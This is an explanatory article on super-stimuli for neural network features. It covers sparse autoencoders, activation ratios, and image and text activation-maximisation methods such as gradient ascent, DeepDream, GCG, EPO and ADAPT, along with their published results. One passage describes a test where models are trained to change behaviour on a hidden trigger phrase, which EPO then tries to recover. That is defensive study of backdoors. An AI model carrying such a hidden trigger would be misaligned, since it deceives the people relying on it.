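# Super-stimuli for model features: inputs optimised to drive activations beyond their natural range, and what they show about feature meaning

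## Features, their natural range, and what counts as a super-stimulus

A feature is a unit or a direction inside a neural network. Its activation is the number it outputs on a given input, which researchers read as a signal for something in that input, such as a goldfish or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A super-stimulus for a feature is an input, usually an image or a short text, that an optimisation procedure has built to activate the feature more strongly than any input found by searching ordinary data. The term goes back to the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who coined "supernormal stimuli" for dummies that set off an instinct more strongly than the thing it evolved for (Barrett, 2016, *Supernormal Stimuli*). For example, birds with small, pale blue eggs preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster ones (*The Scientist*).

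Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, usually work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An optimiser can often find inputs that activate it even more. Researchers disagree about whether these super-stimuli are better evidence about the feature or evidence about something else.

### Neurons and latents

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, sums the products, adds a learned constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an image classifier, which sorts photographs into categories, engineers train each neuron in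 the last layer to represent one category, so its meaning is known. They don't assign meanings to neurons in earlier layers, so researchers have to infer what those neurons represent.

Many of these inner neurons don't fit any single description. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses about why. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. The second, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference,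 meaning that a feature picks up activation from other features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and latents are now the kind of feature that researchers most often study in language models. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

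$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state from those activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at one place. In a language model, that is the list of numbers a chosen layer holds for one token (a word or piece of a word). The dictionary has $F$ latents. Latent $i$ has encoder weights $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$, one for each number in $\mathbf{x}$, and a bias $b^{enc}_i$. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The output $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$. In the decoder, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes to the sum, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$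 is the reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$.

As a toy example, if a model's state is only two numbers, a latent might have encoder weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1. On the state (3, 1), the latent's activation is 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. On (0, 1), the total is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. On (30, 10), the activation is 34. The equation gives the activation a minimum of 0 but no maximum, so any upper limit comes from the states that real inputs can produce in the model.

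Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity small, on average over many states:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the length of the decoder vector, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match, with no change to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector and call the product the feature activation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that other designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity through the function that replaces ReLU.

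SAE dictionaries are large. For an image network, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns the 768 numbers that describe one patch of a picture into 8,192 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states. The dictionaries therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, so their latents may not represent all of the model's features.

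### How features get their labels

After training, a latent is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run the model over a large collection of texts, record where the latent is active, and read the texts that activate it most strongly. A person or another language model then writes the feature's label, a short description that fits those texts.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most. For feature 31164353 of the largest dictionary, the examples shown all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so they labelled it accordingly. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features by how well the text fitted the label. Texts with strong activations fitted very well, and texts with weaker ones fitted less well. The bridge feature, for example, is also weakly active on other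 San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments, and a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They had picked the four because they were easy to interpret, so the typical label probably fits less well.

Such a label describes only the top examples from one dataset. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) points out that this dataset is typically smaller than the model's training data, and that when two properties often occur together in it, such as a topic and the language people discuss it in, they are hard to tell apart from the top examples alone. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it was mostly about recent celebrities, but optimised texts that referred to famous people of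 the past activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents and their top examples. It was active mostly on the number "1".

### The natural range and the activation ratio

The natural range of a feature is the set of activations it shows on ordinary data, and its dataset maximum is the highest of them. Neither means much without the name and size of the dataset. The activation ratio puts an optimised input on this scale:

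$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{\text{activation on the optimised input}}{\text{dataset maximum}}$$

A ratio is necessary because raw activations have no common unit. An activation of 40 may be extreme for one feature and routine for another. Cardoso and colleagues found that dataset maxima in the language model Gemma 2 2B are typically much higher in later layers than in earlier ones. An input is a super-stimulus when the ratio is above 1.

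The definition comes from a vision paper, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), which defines super stimuli as "images that trigger higher activation than any image in ImageNet", a photograph collection. Xiao and Kreiman were testing XDream, a method they had helped develop for finding the images that most excite neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Recording from living neurons is slow, so they used units of image classifiers instead. Their worked example is the "goldfish" neuron in the last layer of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They used XDream to generate 500 successive batches of 20 images, each bred from the images in the previous batch that activated the neuron more strongly. Activation levelled off after about 300 batches, and the best image in the last batch produced an activation of 72.42. They also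 ran all 1,431,167 ImageNet images through the network, and the highest activation was 40.55, from a photograph of a goldfish. The activation ratio, which they call "relative activation", is therefore 72.42 / 40.55, or 1.79.

That definition has to name its dataset because the score depends on how many images are in the comparison. For the same example, the journal version of the work, *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), reports that the best of 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images reached only 30.67. Against that smaller sample, the same optimised image would score 2.36. Across several layers of the network, Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size, so each tenfold increase in images adds a similar, modest amount. A dataset maximum is therefore a lower bound on the highest activation natural inputs can produce,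 and a larger search will usually raise it slightly.

Expanding the search from 10,000 images to 1.43 million raised the goldfish maximum by about 10, or between 4 and 5 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a search would need more than ten trillion photographs to reach the optimised image's activation of 72.42. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and nobody knows whether the trend holds that far, but it suggests that the optimised image is not just a photograph missing from ImageNet. Experiments on real neurons typically use far fewer images, between 100 and 10,000 according to Xiao and Kreiman, so "stronger than any natural image" is a much weaker claim for a neuron than for a unit in CaffeNet.

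Roughly 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The dataset maximum of such a latent on that sample is zero, so any text that activates it lies outside its natural range, and its activation ratio is undefined.

### Three comparisons

Claims that an input activates a feature "many times more than normal" can refer to different baselines. In an invented example, a latent labelled "legalisation of drugs" has an average activation of 4 on the tokens where it is active, a dataset maximum of 40, and an activation of 10 on one newspaper sentence. An optimiser produces a text that reaches 30. That is 7.5 times the average and three times the activation on the newspaper sentence, but only 0.75 times the dataset maximum, so the text is not a super-stimulus.

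Most features are weakly active far more often than they are strongly active, so many ordinary texts far exceed a feature's average activation when active. A comparison with one chosen example depends on who chose the example and how. It can be useful for rewriting that sentence to raise the activation, but it gives no information about the rest of the natural range. Only the comparison with the dataset maximum bears on whether the optimiser has gone beyond what ordinary data produced.

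Work on language models has mostly settled on that last comparison. Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the highest one among examples from a training corpus. Cardoso and colleagues do the same with Neuronpedia's top example, and also report an "activation rank", the place an optimised text would take among the 15 strongest distinct dataset examples, from 1 (above them all) to 16 (below them all). The rank adds information that the ratio lacks, because a text with a ratio of 0.9 might fall just below a single outlier or below many similar examples.

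In text, a latent has a separate activation at every token, so researchers have to choose which one to measure. Cardoso and colleagues measure an optimised prompt at its last token, while Graham and colleagues, in their main comparison, take the highest activation anywhere in the text. Their results are therefore not quite on the same scale, even for the same model.

### What the extreme input is evidence of

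The goldfish neuron's role was fairly clear because its category was fixed before training. Even with a fixed category, though, an optimised image need not look like the object named in the label. For the CaffeNet neuron whose category is "loudspeaker", the ImageNet image that activates it most is a picture of a loudspeaker. The optimised image activates it more strongly, but Xiao and Kreiman describe that image as containing features reminiscent of loudspeakers without depicting a realistic object. They caution that finding an optimal stimulus, or even a varied set of them, does not fully explain what a neuron does.

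A latent in the middle of a language model has no assigned category to check the extreme input against. This makes it harder to avoid the question of whether that input shows what the feature represents or only what drives its activation up.

One view is that a super-stimulus shows what a feature represents more clearly than natural examples do, because the optimiser selects for whatever raises the activation and leaves out what merely tends to occur with it. Another is that a super-stimulus activates the feature through many overlapping directions at once, so it shows how their contributions add up but little about the concept. A third is that a feature's meaning changes with its activation level, so an extreme input may be a fair guide to what the feature means at high activations but a poor guide to what it means at the levels ordinary inputs produce.

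## How optimised inputs are made for images and for text

Whichever of these views is right, super-stimuli all come from the same kind of search. Researchers freeze the network's weights, choose a feature, and look for the input that makes it as active as possible:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\ a(u)$$

Activation maximisation is the problem of finding $u^*$, the input $u$ that gives the highest feature activation $a(u)$. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this problem to Erhan, Bengio and others. No practical method is sure to find $u^*$ in a large network, because the activation has many separate peaks and a search that climbs from some starting input may stop short of the highest one.

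### Gradient ascent on an image

Images suit this kind of search because an image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel in a colour picture, and a small change to any of them usually changes the activation only slightly. The basic procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the feature's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation rises as that value increases.
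4. Change each pixel value by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, until the activation reaches a chosen level or the budget of steps runs out.

In symbols, step 4 is

$$u_{s+1} = u_s + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(u_s)}{\partial u_s}$$

where $u_s$ is the image after $s$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Suppose an image had only two pixel values, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a step size of 0.1. The first value would go up by 0.2 and the second down by 0.1, and the activation would rise by about 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

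Researchers also have to choose which number to maximise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximise the activation of a channel, which is one detector applied at every position in the image. To visualise a category in a classifier's last layer, they prefer to maximise its raw score instead of its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other categories' scores rather than raise its own.

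Without further constraints, gradient ascent tends to produce noise. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" neuron of CaffeNet, the classifier with the goldfish neuron. The optimised image strongly activates the neuron, and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person would see only a fine-grained pattern. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand what causes such patterns, but they think an important part of the cause is layers that shrink the image by pooling neighbouring values or skipping positions. These layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and gradient ascent adds it to the image at every step.

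### Regularisers and the Fourier parameterisation

The usual remedy is a regulariser. In its simplest form, this is a penalty $R(u)$ that researchers subtract from the activation, so that the search maximises $a(u) - R(u)$ instead. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses two penalties at once to visualise SAE latents in an image classifier:

$$a(u) - \lambda_{L2}\,\|u\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(u)$$

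The first penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme ones. The second is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(u) = \sum_{c,i,j}\sqrt{(u_{c,i+1,j}-u_{c,i,j})^2+(u_{c,i,j+1}-u_{c,i,j})^2}$$

Here $c$ is the colour channel, and $i$ and $j$ are the row and column. A row of eleven pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 10, while one that rises evenly from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. The constants $\lambda_{L2}$ and $\lambda_{TV}$ set the weight of each penalty. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step, which also removes fine noise. Olah and colleagues note that both methods discourage real edges too.

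With random transformations, the program shifts, scales and rotates the image by small random amounts before each step, then computes the gradient on the altered copy. Noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working when the image moves, so patterns that survive small movements build up instead. Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by up to 5% either way, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding. Flovik uses a similar sequence.

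Olah and colleagues also change how the program stores the image. In the Fourier parameterisation, the image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ripples, and the search adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. If $z$ is the list of strengths and $F$ is the matrix that turns them into pixels, then $u = Fz$, and one step of gradient ascent on $z$ changes the image by

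$$\epsilon\,F F^{\top}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial u}$$

In ordinary photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues scale the waves to even out the energy, so $FF^{\top}$ enlarges the broad parts of the gradient and shrinks the fine ones. They treat colour similarly, using correlations between colours that they measured in the training images.

This changes which peak the search is likely to climb but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change the peaks' positions or heights. Olah and colleagues can't tell whether it mainly speeds up the search or also affects where it ends. They ran most of their searches for 2,560 steps and found that gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so even a long image search may stop short of the peak.

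A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that adjusts 4,096 numbers, which a generator network trained on real photographs turns into a picture. The results look far more natural, but it is harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the feature and how much from the generator. The breeding method that Xiao and Kreiman used on the goldfish neuron needs no gradients, so it also works on living neurons, for which gradients can't be computed.

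### DeepDream

DeepDream is a close relative of these methods. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, start from a photograph instead of noise, and they choose a whole layer instead of one feature. The program then changes the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already detects in it. Olah and colleagues give the objective as the squared activations of the layer, and its gradient explains the effect:

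$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\sum_j a_j(u)^2 = \sum_j 2\,a_j(u)\,\frac{\partial a_j(u)}{\partial u}$$

Each step weights unit $j$'s influence on the image by its current activation, so a unit at 4 has eight times the weight of a unit at 0.5. This strengthens faint resemblances in the photograph. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first steps make it more birdlike, which activates the bird-related units more, and further steps turn it into a detailed bird.

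The result depends on the layer and the photograph. Lower layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones add whole objects. Towers and pagodas tend to appear on horizons, and birds and insects on leaves. Mordvintsev and colleagues also fed the output back in, zooming slightly each time, to get an endless stream of new images, and they could start this loop from noise as well.

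DeepDream optimises an image to increase activations across a whole layer, so it may not push any single feature above its dataset maximum. A DeepDream image is therefore not necessarily a super-stimulus for any particular feature.

### Why plain gradient ascent fails on text

Text can't be changed in small steps, as an image can. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can go gradually from green to red, but no series of words leads gradually from "green" to "red". A language model does turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and gradient ascent can change those numbers freely, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any token.

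Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised word embeddings to activate neurons in a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and the nearest real word's embedding was only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they replaced the optimised embeddings with the nearest real words, the resulting phrases activated the neurons less than phrases they found by searching the captions.

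They had more success with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Each position in the text holds a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The weight of word $v$ is

$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log q_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big((\log q_w + g_w)/\tau\big)}$$

where $q_v$ is the probability that the search has learned for the word, $g_v$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature, which the program slowly lowers. Suppose there are two words, and the value of $\log q_v + g_v$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, the first word has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the mixture has in effect become a single word.

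Poerner and colleagues found that this produced five-word strings that activated neurons more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. For one neuron the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", and the optimised string was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas". (The misspelling is in the model's dictionary.)

The method worked much less well on BERT, a larger language model that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler began each run with one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the neuron. Since the search could change the words freely, the final activation should have been at least as high as the starting one, but it was often lower.

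To find out why, they let the program change only one word. In one run, the best word for the empty place was "hands", but the mixture gave it very little weight early on. As the temperature fell, the program could no longer return to it, and the run ended with a choice of three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron was strongly active on "for" but not on the words with the most similar embeddings. This is a more basic problem, because gradient ascent depends on nearby inputs having similar activations.

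### Searching with token gradients

Later methods work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest which ones to try. Let $f(t)$ be the feature's activation on a prompt $t$, let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let $w_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. If the program replaces the current token $t_i$ with $v$, the activation changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\cdot\left(w_v - w_{t_i}\right)$$

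A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about half a million single swaps. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all of them, whereas testing each one would take half a million forward passes. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeats four steps:

1. Compute the estimates for the current prompt.
2. Make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
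3. Create a batch of new prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on the batch and keep the prompt with the highest activation.

Cardoso and colleagues ran it with shortlists of 512 tokens and batches of 32 prompts. The method chooses which prompt to keep by its real activation in the model, so a bad estimate wastes a trial but cannot make a prompt look better than it is.

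The ReLU in an SAE's encoder gives an inactive latent an activation and gradient of 0, so the gradient-based estimate is the same for every token and can't be used to choose between them. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* when they tried to activate two latents at once. They added an offset before the ReLU so that an inactive latent still had a gradient.

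### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, since nothing in it favours readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a fluency penalty and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big)$$

The prompt has $n$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the language model $m$ gives to the next token given the previous ones. A token with a probability of one in 40 has a cross-entropy of about 3.7, which is also the average for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text collection. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as reasonably close to ordinary text.

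The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation. For one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, EPO found both a readable prompt and a garbled one. The readable prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The garbled one, which ends in "example,", has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), and the readable one scores higher when $\lambda$ is 1 (3.86 to 2.00). Their scores are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.6.

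No single weight suits every feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues keep a population of eight prompts, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10. In every round, the program makes 32 variants of each prompt, each by swapping one token for another from the prompt's gradient shortlists. It scores all 256 variants at all eight weights and keeps the best one at each weight for the next round. The same variant can be chosen at several weights, and results were much worse when Thompson and colleagues didn't allow this. The final population ranges from fluent prompts with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations, and the researcher picks from it. GCG is EPO with one prompt and a weight of zero.

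Both algorithms often get stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO picks a weight at random and discards every prompt except the best one at that weight. Within ten rounds of a restart, the new population is typically better than the old one at every weight. A full run of 300 rounds tests about 77,000 prompts and takes around 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Shabalin and colleagues adapted EPO to SAE latents in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Their version draws replacement tokens from the model's predictions, ignores the gradient shortlist in a fifth of cases, and sometimes moves a token to another position. The fluency penalty also made many prompts begin with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", because the model gave unusual tokens like these a high probability at the start of a text. They removed these fragments by putting the standard opening of a chat message in front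 of every prompt.

Graham and colleagues developed two variants of EPO to get around its limit of one token swap at a time. In one, the language model GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes new ones. In the other, every 15 rounds, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the rest, and a second language model replaces the remaining tokens. Each variant found stronger activations than standard EPO on most of the tested latents.

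### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address the failures they saw in earlier methods. GCG did better in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and beam search, which doesn't use gradients, did slightly better in the last layers, so they combined the two.

ADAPT starts with beam search. It takes a large set of single tokens, extends each with tokens that are likely under the model, keeps the sequences that most activate the latent, and extends those in turn. Because only the activation at the last token counts, a search that could only add tokens at the end would produce "foo foo foo" for a latent that is active only on the word "foo", even though a better text before a single "foo" might activate the latent more. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

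The main loop then runs for 25 rounds. In each round, the program randomly chooses either the gradient-guided swap from GCG or a mutation that takes its new token from the model's own predictions, which needs no backward pass.

The prompts are divided into three groups, each with its own starting beam. Each group always keeps two places for its best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its share. Without these limits, minor variations on one successful prompt would soon fill the population. Cardoso and colleagues think this happens in EPO, which did worse than GCG in their tests. EPO uses its budget on variations of roughly one prompt, while for GCG they improved six prompts independently and reported the best result.

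ADAPT's fluency penalty comes in late. Its weight in round $s$ is

$$\lambda_s = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+\exp\big(-c\,(s-s_{\mathrm{mid}})\big)}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the full weight (3 in their tests), $s_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the round at which the weight reaches half of that, and $c$ sets how sharply it rises. Only cross-entropy above a chosen threshold counts. If the threshold were 5, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 7 would lose almost nothing in the early rounds, 3 units of activation at the midpoint, and nearly 6 once the weight was close to its maximum. The search can thus find a strong prompt first and tidy it up afterwards.

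In a comparison on 486 latents, ADAPT found an input that activated the latent more strongly than GCG's input in 70.4% of cases, EPO's in 78.6%, and that of beam search alone in 84.0%.

### Why searches fail

All these methods move towards a local optimum, a prompt that no single allowed change improves. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Changing either token alone turns the word into nonsense, which reduces fluency and may not increase activation, so the search never goes on to change both. In a related test, Graham and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour when a particular phrase appeared, then used EPO to look for the phrase. EPO occasionally found one-token phrases but never longer ones, which the researchers knew existed. In this test, EPO was maximising the model's output, which is a less direct target than a feature.

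The gradient is also a poor guide to which tokens will help, because it describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 latents by replaying earlier GCG runs and trying new swaps along the way. Among the swaps from the gradient's shortlist that raised the activation, tokens near the bottom of the list were almost as common as tokens near the top. Those near the top did account for an outsized share of the total gain, so the gradient still helps find occasional large improvements. It also underestimated many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

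Results also depend heavily on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents, most of them hard ones. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same start was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. With a gap that size, one run might reach 0.9 times the dataset maximum and another 1.1 times, so only the second would suggest that the latent has a super-stimulus. Thompson and colleagues saw a much wider spread when they ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, with the highest activation in each run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. Image searches seem to be steadier, as Nguyen and colleagues report that starting from different noise images often leads to similar results.

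The starting prompt also matters. In the same GCG experiment, a starting prompt written by a language model beat one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues tested only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they had done best and worst in earlier runs, so the result is weak evidence about written and random starts in general. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to push a model's internal state away from directions linked to unwanted traits such as flattery. Random starts tended to produce fragmented prompts, while a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" led to more fluent ones that worked about as well.

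Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search by keeping it from getting stuck in gibberish. They added a constant penalty to GCG at four strengths, and the stronger penalties gave lower activations. Low activation from a heavily penalised search may therefore reflect the penalty more than the feature.

A failed search therefore does not show that no stronger input exists. If a search does find one, anyone can confirm it by running the prompt through the model and measuring the activation. So the highest activation found is only a lower bound on the feature's maximum. Even ADAPT misses stronger inputs, since GCG found a prompt with a higher activation than ADAPT's best on 29.6% of the 486 latents.

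## How far optimised inputs exceed natural activations

How far an optimised input exceeds a feature's natural activation depends on the baseline. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an optimised image that raises a model's prediction of activity in the brain's face area about four times as much as one chosen face photograph does. The dataset maximum is a much higher baseline, and published results range from prompts that fall well short of it to inputs that average between 3 and 4 times that maximum.

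The four main sets of measurements differ in their features, their natural inputs and the limits on the search:

| Study | Features | Natural inputs | Limits on the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Kreiman | About 2,800 units in seven image classifiers | 1.43 million ImageNet images | 10,000 generated images per unit | Vast majority of units above 1 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Neurons in Pythia-12B | Top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile | 12 tokens, with a fluency penalty | Above the dataset maximum on both neurons compared |
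| Graham and colleagues | SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B | Top examples from Neuronpedia | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | Above the top examples on about 95% of latents |
| Cardoso and colleagues | 486 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B | Top example from Neuronpedia | About 10 tokens, 80 seconds per run | Some latents above 1, others below |

### Units in image classifiers

The goldfish neuron, with its ratio of 1.79, was one of roughly 100 units that Xiao and Kreiman tested in each of four layers of seven classifiers. The optimised images beat all of ImageNet by a statistically significant margin in 26 of the 28 layers. In the other two, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, they did not significantly beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs.

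In every network, the ratios were higher in late layers than in early layers or the output layer. The generator that produced the images was built from a late layer of CaffeNet, which might have favoured late units. Xiao and Kreiman checked this by using generators built from other layers, and CaffeNet's late layer still had the higher ratios. The ratios may be low in early layers because units there respond to small, simple patterns such as edges, and a million photographs contain most such patterns in a strong form.

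The search probably missed the highest possible activation for many units in the later layers. Xiao and Kreiman tested this by starting some searches from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most and others from the 20 that activated it least. A search that always found the maximum would give the same final ratio from either start. In CaffeNet's output layer, starting from the most activating photographs raised the typical ratio by 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how they converted the photographs into the generator's format. In an early layer, the choice of starting photographs made no significant difference.

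They also added random noise to the activations to imitate real neurons, whose responses to the same image vary. With this noise, the search exceeded the ImageNet maximum by a significant margin in only two of five layers.

Comparable figures for SAE latents in vision models are scarce. Flovik optimises images for such latents to reveal the pattern each one detects, which doesn't require a comparison with the dataset maximum.

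### Neurons in Pythia-12B

In language models, the excess can be modest when the prompts have to be readable. Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for ordinary text, optimised prompts produced activations higher than those of dataset examples by 1 to 1.5. The readable prompt quoted earlier has an activation of 7.34, so the best dataset examples of similar fluency probably reached about 6, which gives a ratio of roughly 1.2. If no dataset example went much above 6, the garbled prompt with an activation of 10.16 has a ratio of about 1.7.

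The optimised prompts come from the 60 runs mentioned earlier. The runs' highest activations at a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6.

For a second neuron, in layer 3, the optimised prompts exceeded the dataset maximum of 4.6. For random directions in the model's internal state, the advantage disappeared when the prompts had to be fluent, and a scan of 100 million tokens found slightly higher activations than the optimiser did.

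### Latents in ContextBench

The strongest support for "many times" comes from ContextBench, a benchmark by Graham and colleagues. It includes 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the latents by hand for variety and excluded any that were active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. The published win rates seem to cover only the 102 Gemma latents, because they are nearly identical to those in an appendix restricted to the Gemma latents.

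On these latents, standard EPO found text that produced a higher activation than the top corpus examples in about 95% of cases. The variant that uses GPT-4o did equally well, and the one that refills part of the text with a second language model reached 97%. GPT-4o on its own, given the top examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent, beat the top corpus examples only 17% of the time, so knowing what a latent is supposed to represent was rarely enough to write a super-stimulus for it.

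All these figures include only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this band to match human-written text, but its upper end is generous, corresponding to a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,100. The garbled Pythia prompt, at 8.16, would fall inside the band, although that score was computed with a different model. The 95% figure can therefore include latents for which the optimiser found only unnatural-looking text.

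The average activation ratios for text in the band were 3.1 for standard EPO, 3.6 for the GPT-4o variant and 3.8 for the refilling variant. The fluency limit had little effect on EPO's average, which rose only to 3.3 when text outside the band was included. The highest ratio for any optimised text was 27.5.

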